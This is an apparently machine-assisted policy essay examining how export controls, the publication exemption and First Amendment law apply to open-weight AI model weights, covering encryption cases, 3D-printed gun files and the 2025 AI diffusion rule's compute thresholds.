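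Another reason is the value of open science. Researchers find errors and build on each other's work because they can read it, and requiring a licence for every paper with a foreign reader would badly slow this down. In 1985, presidential directive NSDD-189 made it US policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification where national security required secrecy. The EU list defines "basic scientific research" as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. A company would struggle to show that training a commercial model meets this definition. But many outside researchers depend on the weights such companies publish, so the scientific case for open models rests more on their use in research than on the developer's purpose.

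The remaining reason is that publishing may be protected speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes, a requirement lawyers call a *prior restraint*. In 1978, the Justice Department advised that export controls requiring a licence to publish cryptography research were unconstitutional for this reason. Other countries also protect expression, but their courts may let the government restrict it more. If model weights are not speech, this reason doesn't apply to releasing them, although the scientific and practical reasons may still apply.

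### Does the first publication need permission?

For AI, the most important question about the exemption is whether it covers the act of publishing or only information that is already public. Officials could review a model before release, when a refusal could still prevent harm, only if the exemption does not cover publishing.

The EAR exempt the act of publishing, so an author can take information out of export control by publishing it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *EAR Definitions FAQs*, a researcher asks about sending a foreign journal a paper on a subject that normally requires a licence for every country except Canada. BIS answers that the researcher needs no licence because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

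If a control list entry covered a set of model weights, sending them privately to one company in France could require a licence, but posting them for the whole world would not, because published information is exempt. The same was true of the 2015 proposal on intrusion software. The 2025 AI diffusion rule also excluded published weights because of section 734.7.

The exemption is narrower under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR cover military items and the technical data for making them. They also exempt information in the public domain, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described in 2015 as a long-standing position of both agencies. But the State Department has claimed that a person may need its approval to put technical data into the public domain. *Publication is not a Panacea*, a guide by the law firm Centre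 Law Group, warns that technical data is freed from the ITAR only if it becomes public in one of the ways the regulations recognise or with the department's explicit authorisation.

A footnote in the ITAR once required people to get government approval before publishing technical data. The State Department removed it in 1984 after warnings from the Justice Department. In June 2015, the State Department proposed adding an approval requirement to the definition of public domain, and said this would only clarify existing law. Under the proposal, people would also have broken the rules if they passed on data they knew had been published without approval. Many researchers and gun owners objected, and the department did not adopt that part of the proposal.

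The State Department has a good argument for requiring approval before publication. Without that requirement, someone could lawfully escape the controls on a missile design by uploading it, which would do more damage than the private transfers the controls restrict. Under the EAR, the government accepts this risk for dual-use information, much of which has many civilian readers, and relies on classification to protect real secrets. Classification works less well for models built by private developers. The government can classify its own information, but it has not classified most commercial model weights, and it may not know what a model can do until the developer has finished training it.

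A Dutch case shows that the question is open in Europe too. In 2011 Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the paper to the US journal *Science*. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012, and went to court over whether he had needed it. A Dutch court ruled against him in 2013, finding that the methods in the paper were not already public and that the exemption for basic research did not cover them. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015, but only because Fouchier already had his licence and so had nothing to gain from the case.

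The EU definition helps explain the difference from the US, because it places information in the public domain only if it "has been made available", and an unpublished paper has not been. A European government could use the same reading to require a licence before a developer posts controlled weights. The 2025 editions of the EU and Wassenaar lists had no entry for model weights, so the government would first need to control them through a national list or another power.

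### Encryption and the limits on key length

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. This makes key length a convenient performance parameter. From 1992 the US let companies export certain mass-market encryption software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A computer can very quickly test all of the about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys.

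Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the US and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the foreign version in eight days, using spare time on computers he already had access to.

At the end of 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain customers' keys. This made searching all the keys 65,536 times harder. Even so, in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

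Like the limits on computers, the limits on key length had to rise as technology improved. They also harmed civilians more directly, because a weak key exposed ordinary customers to criminals as well as to US intelligence. Some of this harm outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could force some modern browsers to use them, a flaw that became known as FREAK. A rule that made developers weaken open models before release could similarly leave defenders with worse tools for years.

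### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Export rules covered encryption source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, as well as finished products. Until 1996 most encryption was on the US Munitions List, so researchers who wanted to share a program had to deal with the State Department.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which has encryption source code printed in the back. The department confirmed that anyone could export the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the department told him it was a defence article that needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the department's decision, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code on the disk could do, not the ideas it expressed.

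The distinction makes some sense, since a user can run a program from a disk at once but would first have to type or scan it from a book. However, scanning is not very hard. In 1997, volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP, a popular encryption program, by scanning its source code from books that had left the US legally.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. A district court found that both were protected speech and compared source code with mathematical and musical notation.

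While the case continued, the government moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list under an executive order of November 1996. Commerce normally exempted published software, but the order justified controlling encryption programs because of their "functional capacity", regardless of any information they might also contain. Commerce therefore removed encryption software from the publication exemption but continued to exempt printed books.

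In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, as economists use graphs. A computer could also run the code, but the panel held that the government could not ignore the people who read it. The panel did not rule on object code. The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government let Bernstein publish before the court could rule. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although later courts have often cited it.

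Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook, but required a licence for the programs in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the controls, but it required the government to show that the harm was real, and told the lower court to weigh Junger's rights against the government's national security interest. The rules had changed again by then, and no court ever finished weighing the two.

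In these cases, researchers won protection for source code that other people read, but the Sixth Circuit still let the government argue that the danger justified a restriction. The cases therefore establish less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

### How the US treats public encryption code today

In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits on key length for retail products. It also let people post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they told officials where to find it. In 2021 BIS limited the notice requirement to "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved or published. Other public encryption source code is now outside the EAR without any notice.

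Under section 734.7(b), a published encryption program in object code, the form a computer runs, remains subject to the EAR unless its source code, the form people can read, is also public and meets the conditions for exemption.

Open-weight models often resemble a program released without its source code, because many developers withhold the training data or some of the code. Regulators could copy the encryption rule and exempt only models whose developers publish everything. This would please advocates of full open source and help researchers find hidden flaws. It would do little about misuse, though, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer when its training data is public too.

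The notice rule is more useful as a precedent. A developer only has to send one email, and officials learn what is available. Notice at the time of publication was enough for encryption because by 2000 the government had largely given up on stopping the spread of strong encryption. Evaluators would need time to test a very capable model, so notice would have to come some weeks before release. If the government could stop the release during that time, the rule would be much closer to a licence.

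### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D printing the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take them down while it decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

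Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for an order letting it publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused two to one in 2016. The majority weighed the harm of wrongly refusing the order against the harm of wrongly granting it, without deciding whether the files were speech. A wrong refusal would deny the company its right to publish for a limited time, but a wrong grant would leave the files on foreign websites more or less forever. The dissenting judge cited *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In that case, Rozenshtein explains, another appeals court applied the First Amendment to a program for unlocking DVDs but still upheld a ban on distributing it.

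The majority's comparison applies directly to model weights. It gives the government a strong argument for keeping a model private during a short dispute. But it would also justify withholding almost any digital file that officials called dangerous, and a court dispute can last for years.

In 2018 the State Department reversed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the company publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In January 2020 the Trump administration moved many civilian firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Posting the files would then have placed them outside the EAR as published information, so BIS added an exception, section 734.7(c). Another court order delayed the transfer of the gun files until an appeals court lifted the order in 2021.

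Under section 734.7(c), software or technology posted online stays subject to the EAR if it meets two main conditions. It must be for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers (the parts that hold the firing mechanism). It must also be in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that can use it to make the frame, receiver or complete gun. The regulation's examples of such formats are AMF, which describes objects for 3D printers, and G-code, which gives machines step-by-step instructions.

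This exception is narrow and doesn't apply to books about gunsmithing, discussions of the Liberator's design, or files for parts such as magazines. It also settles the question about first publication, since posting the file no longer removes it from export control. BIS created the exception through its own rulemaking, without a new law from Congress, so it could presumably try to do the same for a class of model weights.

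The exception also has a weakness that a rule for weights would share. A person could post a design that needs one more step of conversion and argue that it is not "ready for insertion". In 2023 the developers of Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, published their model in an unfinished form, though for other reasons. They released only the differences between their weights and Meta's, and users who had Meta's weights combined the two. A rule for weights would have to cover any set of files that users could easily turn into a working model.

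Section 734.7(c) also applies only to exports, and a website that could reliably limit downloads to US citizens and permanent residents inside the country would not be exporting anything. New Jersey addressed this gap in 2018 by making it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to most people in the state. Export controls alone would similarly leave a dangerous AI model available to Americans, some of whom might misuse or leak it.

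The more basic difficulty is that a gun file has essentially one use, so BIS could describe the hazard in a sentence. The closest equivalent in AI would be a model fine-tuned specifically to produce weapons designs. An exception wide enough to cover general-purpose models would restrict a great deal of harmless publishing.

### Are model weights speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein argues that it generally does not. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading billions of numbers, and must run it or analyse it with other software. In his view, weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, which makes them closer to object code than to the source code in Bernstein.

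He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because they convey information about themselves. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who imagined someone explaining a new padlock by handing it over. The recipient may learn more from the padlock than from any written description, but that does not make it speech. If it did, almost every object and action would be speech, and the government could regulate very little.

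The other side's best reply is that banning a language model may burden its users' speech, whether or not the weights are themselves speech, because people use models to write and to find information. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it burdened newspapers, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting AI outputs partly because people have a right to receive information. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

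Rozenshtein agrees that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unprotected, and that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But he points out that most people use AI through closed or cloud services and don't need the weights. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Fable's users lost access in June 2026 and could do nothing about it. Users with their own copy of a model don't face that risk, and they can ask it questions without a company keeping a record.

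Developers may also have a First Amendment claim. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court applied the protection for editorial judgment to social media companies choosing which posts to show. A developer similarly chooses what a model will discuss and how. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, compares the "constitution" of values that Anthropic's employees write and use to train its Claude models with a designer's wedding websites, which the Supreme Court treated as pure speech. This argument is strongest for models whose developers have deliberately given them a point of view, and weaker for dangerous abilities that emerged from training without anyone intending to express anything.

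Rozenshtein has the better case on the narrow question of whether a file of weights is itself expression. But that doesn't settle whether the government may restrict its release, because the claims of users and developers don't depend on anyone reading the weights. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

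If the First Amendment does apply, the result will depend heavily on how officials write the rule. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to rules that target what speech is about, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. They apply a more lenient test to rules that are neutral about content. A compute threshold looks neutral because it doesn't depend on what a model says. A test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen is more likely to face strict scrutiny because it examines the content of the answers. However, that test also targets the danger more precisely, which would help the government show that the rule is narrow enough.

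The type of danger a model poses also matters. In *Corley*, the court stressed that a program can carry out a task almost immediately, whereas a recipe does nothing until a person understands it and decides to act. A model that breaks into computer networks by itself is more like the program, so the government would find it easier to argue that it was regulating a function than it would with a model that explains laboratory methods. That model is more like the recipe, at least until it can also operate the laboratory equipment.

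### Licensing with procedural safeguards

Regulators may not have to wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections regardless. This is a sensible precaution, because a court could strike down a system without them in its first serious case, perhaps just as a dangerous model was about to be released. Such a system would also give officials broad power over a technology that people increasingly use to write and learn.

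The classic safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the board had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it, and the court had to decide promptly. Courts also expect clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the speaker. The Supreme Court has since relaxed some of these requirements for permit systems that apply regardless of content.

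Ordinary export licensing falls well short of this, because BIS's 90-day limit has exceptions, applicants must bring any appeal themselves, and courts have little power to review the decision. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to very similar features when it found the encryption licensing system unconstitutional. Its opinion is no longer binding, but a developer's lawyers would quote it.

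A licensing system for open release could instead give evaluators a fixed period, such as 30 days, to test a model against a published standard. The developer could then release the weights unless the government persuaded a judge that the model failed. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, which would at least give someone outside the government a chance to question it. But if officials were slow or the judge needed more time, the developer could release the model by default, and no later ruling could undo the release. A judge could reduce this risk by ordering a short delay with a firm end date when the government had already produced serious evidence of danger.

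## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule control, and why did it leave out published weights?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added model weights to the US control list. The new entry covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with a very large amount of computing. BIS's reasons for exempting open models depended heavily on how those models compared with closed ones at the time.

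The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. It required a licence to export them to any country, made exceptions for close allies, and capped how much computing power most other countries could import. The standard cap per country through 2027 was a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H800 chips.

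Chip controls alone would have left a gap, because a foreign army that obtained a finished model's weights would not need the chips to train one. BIS could have controlled a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) or its code. It chose the weights because developers often document the other parts publicly, outsiders can work out much of what is undocumented, and the code produces meaningless output without trained weights.

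### How to count training operations

The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need about a year at full speed to reach the threshold.

BIS used training compute as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, high enough to exclude models that had already spread. Weights of models below that level were stored around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too, so BIS thought controlling them would be ineffective. Goodman and colleagues had proposed a similar lower bound for computers. BIS also reported that technical experts across the government expected the next generation of models, trained at 10²⁶ operations,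 to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. Because this was a forecast, the case for the exact number was stronger on which models officials could control than on which were dangerous.

The entry included a method for counting operations. In a simple network that uses every weight on every piece of training data, processing one piece takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per weight for each piece of data:

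operations = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data, which for a language model are the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. Training one with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceed it. Some models use only part of their weights on each token, so they need fewer operations than the formula gives.

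Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. That exclusion could have created a loophole, because a developer can use one model to write the training data for another. BIS therefore required developers to add the operations used to generate the data if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

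Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A fifth of those operations use unpublished text generated by another of the company's closed models, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Neither training run reaches the threshold alone, but the rule adds them together, so the new model counts as using at least 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and falls under the entry. If an open-weight model had generated the text, the company would have had to add only the operations used to generate it. BIS had good reason to anticipate such workarounds after Nvidia's A800.

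### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every destination. The main exception was for recipients headquartered in one of 19 listed places, according to the regulatory text in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The list included the US, the UK, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, but left out several EU members, such as Poland and Portugal.

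A recipient that qualified could hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, but only in a secure facility. The weights had to be on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. Operators had to monitor and limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights, so that a thief could not copy them unnoticed. The core server areas could not have windows. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these standards.

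Anyone outside the exception needed a licence. For end users headquartered outside the 19 places, or with an ultimate parent headquartered outside them, the regulatory text set a *presumption of denial*, meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. It set no presumption for other applicants. (BIS's introduction to the rule is inconsistent on this point. One passage applies the presumption of denial to every application for weights, and another promises a presumption of approval for the listed destinations.)

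Where a recipient was headquartered mattered more than where it would receive the weights. A Brazilian bank probably could not have got them even for its London office. But a US developer could have kept its own weights in a secure data centre in Brazil. It could have served Brazilian customers from there, including the bank, because the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

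The rule also spared most foreign staff, because BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the 19 places from the deemed export requirement. For both users and staff, the rule was much narrower than Lutnick's 2026 order to Anthropic. BIS was trying to control who possessed a model and left the developer to supervise its use.

### Models trained abroad

A control on American weights alone would have encouraged developers to train their models in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this through a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US export controls to certain foreign items made with the help of American technology. BIS applied the idea to weights by treating advanced chips and computers as major components of a factory, and the weights as the factory's product.

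Under the rule, a Japanese company that trained a model in Osaka on Nvidia chips could have needed US permission to send the weights to a firm in India, even if no American ever handled them. BIS believed that training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations required advanced chips and related equipment, and it had found that many foreign developers used hardware made with US technology. The company could not escape the rule by doing some further training on other hardware.

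This gave the US broad reach over closed models, but only while developers depended on American chip technology. A government that wanted to restrict open releases worldwide could try the same approach. BIS instead exempted the published weights of both foreign and American models.

BIS also warned American cloud companies that a customer in the US might send a model's weights abroad. If a cloud company trained a model above the threshold for the US subsidiary of an Indian firm, for example, the subsidiary might then send the weights to its parent. BIS called this a red flag. The cloud company had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

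### The two notes on open models

Two notes in the entry determined how it treated open models. Note 1 excluded published weights, using the general definition of "published" in section 734.7 of the EAR. It also let companies train published weights further and keep the result private, as long as the further training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference figure set by Note 2, whichever was higher. BIS wanted people to be able to fine-tune open models for useful purposes without bringing them under control.

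Note 2 exempted a closed model from the entry's licence requirement if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best one with published weights. Capability meant the combined score on widely used benchmarks, and the calculation assumed the most efficient published training methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model's weights if a better model was free to download.

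Together with the basic threshold, the notes amount to two formulas:

licence threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and M

further-training allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and M ÷ 4

The allowance was always a quarter of the threshold, so the two would rise together. (BIS's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵ as the fixed part of the allowance, but the regulatory text has 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is also the figure that fits this pattern.)

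Note 2 compared the compute used to train the two models, not their abilities. A closed model that performed worse than the best open one could therefore need a licence if its developer had trained it inefficiently, while a better one could avoid the requirement if its developer had secret methods that needed less compute. BIS noted that closed developers had such methods, and that these were one reason closed models were ahead.

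An exporter could decide for itself whether Note 2 applied, using any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, suggests this to any company that finds doing its own comparison burdensome. Setting M would have taken officials far more work than reading a camera's frame rate off a data sheet, because they would have had to choose the benchmarks, decide which open model was best, and estimate what it would cost to reproduce.

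### What happens when a strong open model appears

Suppose the best open model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its developer used the most efficient published methods, so M is also 8 × 10²⁵. Another developer then publishes a much stronger model, trained just as efficiently with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how the limits change.

| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
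| Reference figure (M) | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Licence threshold for closed models | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Allowance for further training of a published model | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

Before the release, a company needs a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. After the release, it no longer needs one, although its model hasn't changed. A closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations still requires a licence.

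The allowance works in a similar way. If a company trains the older open model further with 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations before the release, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. The further training is within the allowance, so the company can export the result freely. With 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would need a licence.

After the release, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the new model, nearly as many as the older model took to train from scratch. That is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses, and it could give a model substantial new skills. If the company added 10²⁶ operations, it would need a licence to export the result unless it published it. Publication would also let everyone use the allowance again, starting from the published model.

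If someone later found a way to match the new open model with half the compute, M would stay at 3 × 10²⁶, because BIS specified that the figure should not fall with algorithmic improvements. It did this to give exporters certainty. Otherwise, a company might need a licence for a model it had been exporting freely because researchers elsewhere had published a more efficient training method.

This certainty weakens the control over time. With the new method, a developer could train a closed model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations that would have taken 5 × 10²⁶ under the old one. The model would probably be clearly better than the best open one, and it would need no licence. The threshold could go up but never down, and any developer in the world could raise it by publishing a strong enough model. (Whether a control should loosen in this way is a question for the next section.)

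### BIS's case for leaving open models alone

BIS wrote that it was following its general practice of not requiring licences for open-weight models. But it didn't treat this exemption as legally required. It had already excluded files for making guns from the exemption for published material, and it defended exempting open models by weighing the benefits against the risks.

BIS defended leaving out published weights partly on the grounds that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a control above that threshold would not have covered any known model. BIS and other agencies also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, because the open models' developers had used less compute and lacked some of the secret methods.

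The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then argued that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups could use the weights to study whether models were safe and trustworthy, and to develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could apply models in fields where the leading AI developers lacked expertise. BIS gave the example of translation, where small organisations had built many of the best applications on open-weight models. Governments and independent researchers could also examine an open model for dangers and prepare for them.

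BIS cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. The NTIA found that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technology already pose.

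In the diffusion rule, BIS repeated the commitment to monitor open models and consider action if "heightened risks" emerged. This approach was reasonable for 2024, when open models lagged somewhat and there was little evidence of serious harm. But the entry did not require developers of open models to tell BIS anything before a release, so officials might have been able to monitor only models that were already published.

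### One customer or everyone

Suppose a US company has trained an unpublished model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the best open model is well behind. To send the weights to a hospital group based in Brazil, the company needs a licence from BIS, which reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If the company posts the weights on a public website, it doesn't need a licence, even if BIS refused its application the day before. The hospitals can then download the model, but so can the foreign military and intelligence services that the rule was meant to keep it from.

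This result is harder to accept given the danger BIS described. BIS justified the presumption of denial by arguing that the risks from "even one case of diversion" were extreme. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all of its capabilities, and leaked weights would be difficult to stop from spreading. The same is true of weights that a developer publishes on purpose. Yet the security guidelines for data centres, which cover guards, staff vetting and tamper detection, end by stating that nothing in them prevents the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

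BIS did not discuss the contrast directly, but its reasons for exempting open models suggest a justification for it. A private transfer benefits one recipient. BIS observed that the only people who can take advantage of a closed model's weights are the developer, those who negotiate with it or with a company deploying the model, and thieves. Publication carries more risk, but it also helps far more people, including the researchers and security teams who work on defences. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains an advantage over defenders who have never been able to examine them.

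Commercial incentives strengthen this defence. BIS described weights as potentially the most valuable and closely guarded part of a model. A company that has spent heavily on training is unlikely to give the weights away just because it can't sell them to one hospital group. It does have a reason to make the private sale, so requiring a licence for that sale would affect what companies do. In January 2025, companies therefore had little reason to use the loophole, although it was wide in law.

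The defence depends on circumstances that could change. Some developers, including Meta, have published powerful models as a business strategy, so their commercial incentives offer little protection. The argument that open models help defenders also works better for some dangers than for others. A security team may be able to use an open model to find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them, but knowing that a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't make people immune to the pathogen.

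The largest weakness is that "for now" appeared only in BIS's explanation, while Note 1 had no expiry date and no limit on how capable a published model could be. If a developer had been about to publish a model trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations, BIS would have needed a new rule or some other legal power to stop the release, and might not have learned of it until the weights were online.

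### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it. BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and harmed US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). No company ever had to get a licence under ECCN 4E091, so there is no record of how well the threshold or the comparison with open models would have worked.

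The rule stayed in the regulations after the announcement. The department had told its staff not to enforce it, but formally repealing it required another rule. In May 2026, a year later, Congress's audit agency found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The department had written that it had "announced" the rescission in one published version of its announcement and "initiated" it in the other, and it told the auditors that it had only begun the process.

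The GAO accepted that the repeal was not yet final, but concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. The department therefore had to submit that decision to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress vote to overturn new rules. In the meantime, the licence requirement remained in the regulations, and exporters were relying on a promise that it would not be enforced.

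ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic in June 2026, but he cited other powers. The entry would have been of little use to him because BIS had designed it not to cover remote access, which was most of what he wanted to stop.

In late February 2026 the department sent other agencies a draft of the promised replacement, a rule on global access to AI chips. It would have required even close allies to invest more in US data centres before they could buy large quantities of chips. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

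BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which took effect on 19 November. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the diffusion rule's other changes. BIS kept or restored licence requirements for countries it already considered risky and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would divert chips. Morrison Foerster explain that companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

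## Should a control lapse once a comparable model is freely available?

Under the diffusion rule, the threshold for closed models would have risen whenever someone published a strong enough open one. BIS was applying an old argument about *foreign availability*. If a hostile army can buy an equivalent machine from another country, an exporter that refuses to sell to it loses a sale and leaves the army just as well equipped. Wassenaar's members consider foreign availability before they add an item to their list. Removing an existing control is a harder decision, because officials give up whatever protection it still provides.

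The argument for dropping a control once a comparable product is freely available is unusually strong for AI models that anyone can download. But mistakes in applying it are also unusually serious, because officials who wrongly allow a release can't reverse it.

### How US exporters can make the claim

Part 768 of the EAR gives exporters a formal way to claim foreign availability. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the Secretary of Commerce must find that an item of comparable quality exists, that it comes from a source outside US jurisdiction, that the country in question can get it, and that the country can get enough of it to make the US control ineffective. For a country such as China, "enough" means the amount that would meet its military needs, so a foreign firm that makes a handful of machines a year might not count.

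After BIS refuses a licence, a company has 90 days to make such a claim. If the claim succeeds, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in it. An exporter can also ask BIS at any time to remove the control altogether. Catalogues, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness statements count as evidence. The Secretary has four months to decide, starting when BIS thinks it has enough evidence to open an assessment.

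The President can keep a control for national security reasons even after the Secretary finds foreign availability. In that case, the President must actively negotiate with the governments of the supplier countries to end that availability.

The Part 768 procedure covers only national security controls. Many US controls on chemical and biological items rest on foreign policy grounds instead, so a developer might be unable to use the procedure against a control on models that help make pathogens. The procedure also excludes the encryption products that moved off the Munitions List in 1996. President Clinton had determined that exporting them could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. Foreign competition was still one of the reasons the government dropped most of its limits on key length in 2000.

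Successful claims appear to be rare. In one of the best known, SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment makers, filed a claim for plasma etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon. The Commerce Department found that China had its own source of comparable machines and lifted the control in 2015. In October 2023 BIS reimposed controls on some advanced etching machines, and this could still stop future sales.

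The procedure is also out of date. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, and it provides for consultations with CoCom, which closed in 1994. Congress repealed most of the underlying law in 2018, but recognised in the replacement that one country's controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective.

### What would count as a comparable model

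A foreign open-weight model would easily meet most of these criteria, because anyone with an internet connection can get it and a single download is a sufficient quantity. An American open-weight model would not count as a foreign source, even though a buyer in Tehran could download it just as easily. A release rule would have to count published models from every country, as Note 2 of ECCN 4E091 did.

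The remaining criterion is comparable quality, which BIS judges by function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life, and "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control. The last of these is the most useful for AI. If regulators restrict a model because it can break into computer networks, they should compare its ability to do so with that of open models.

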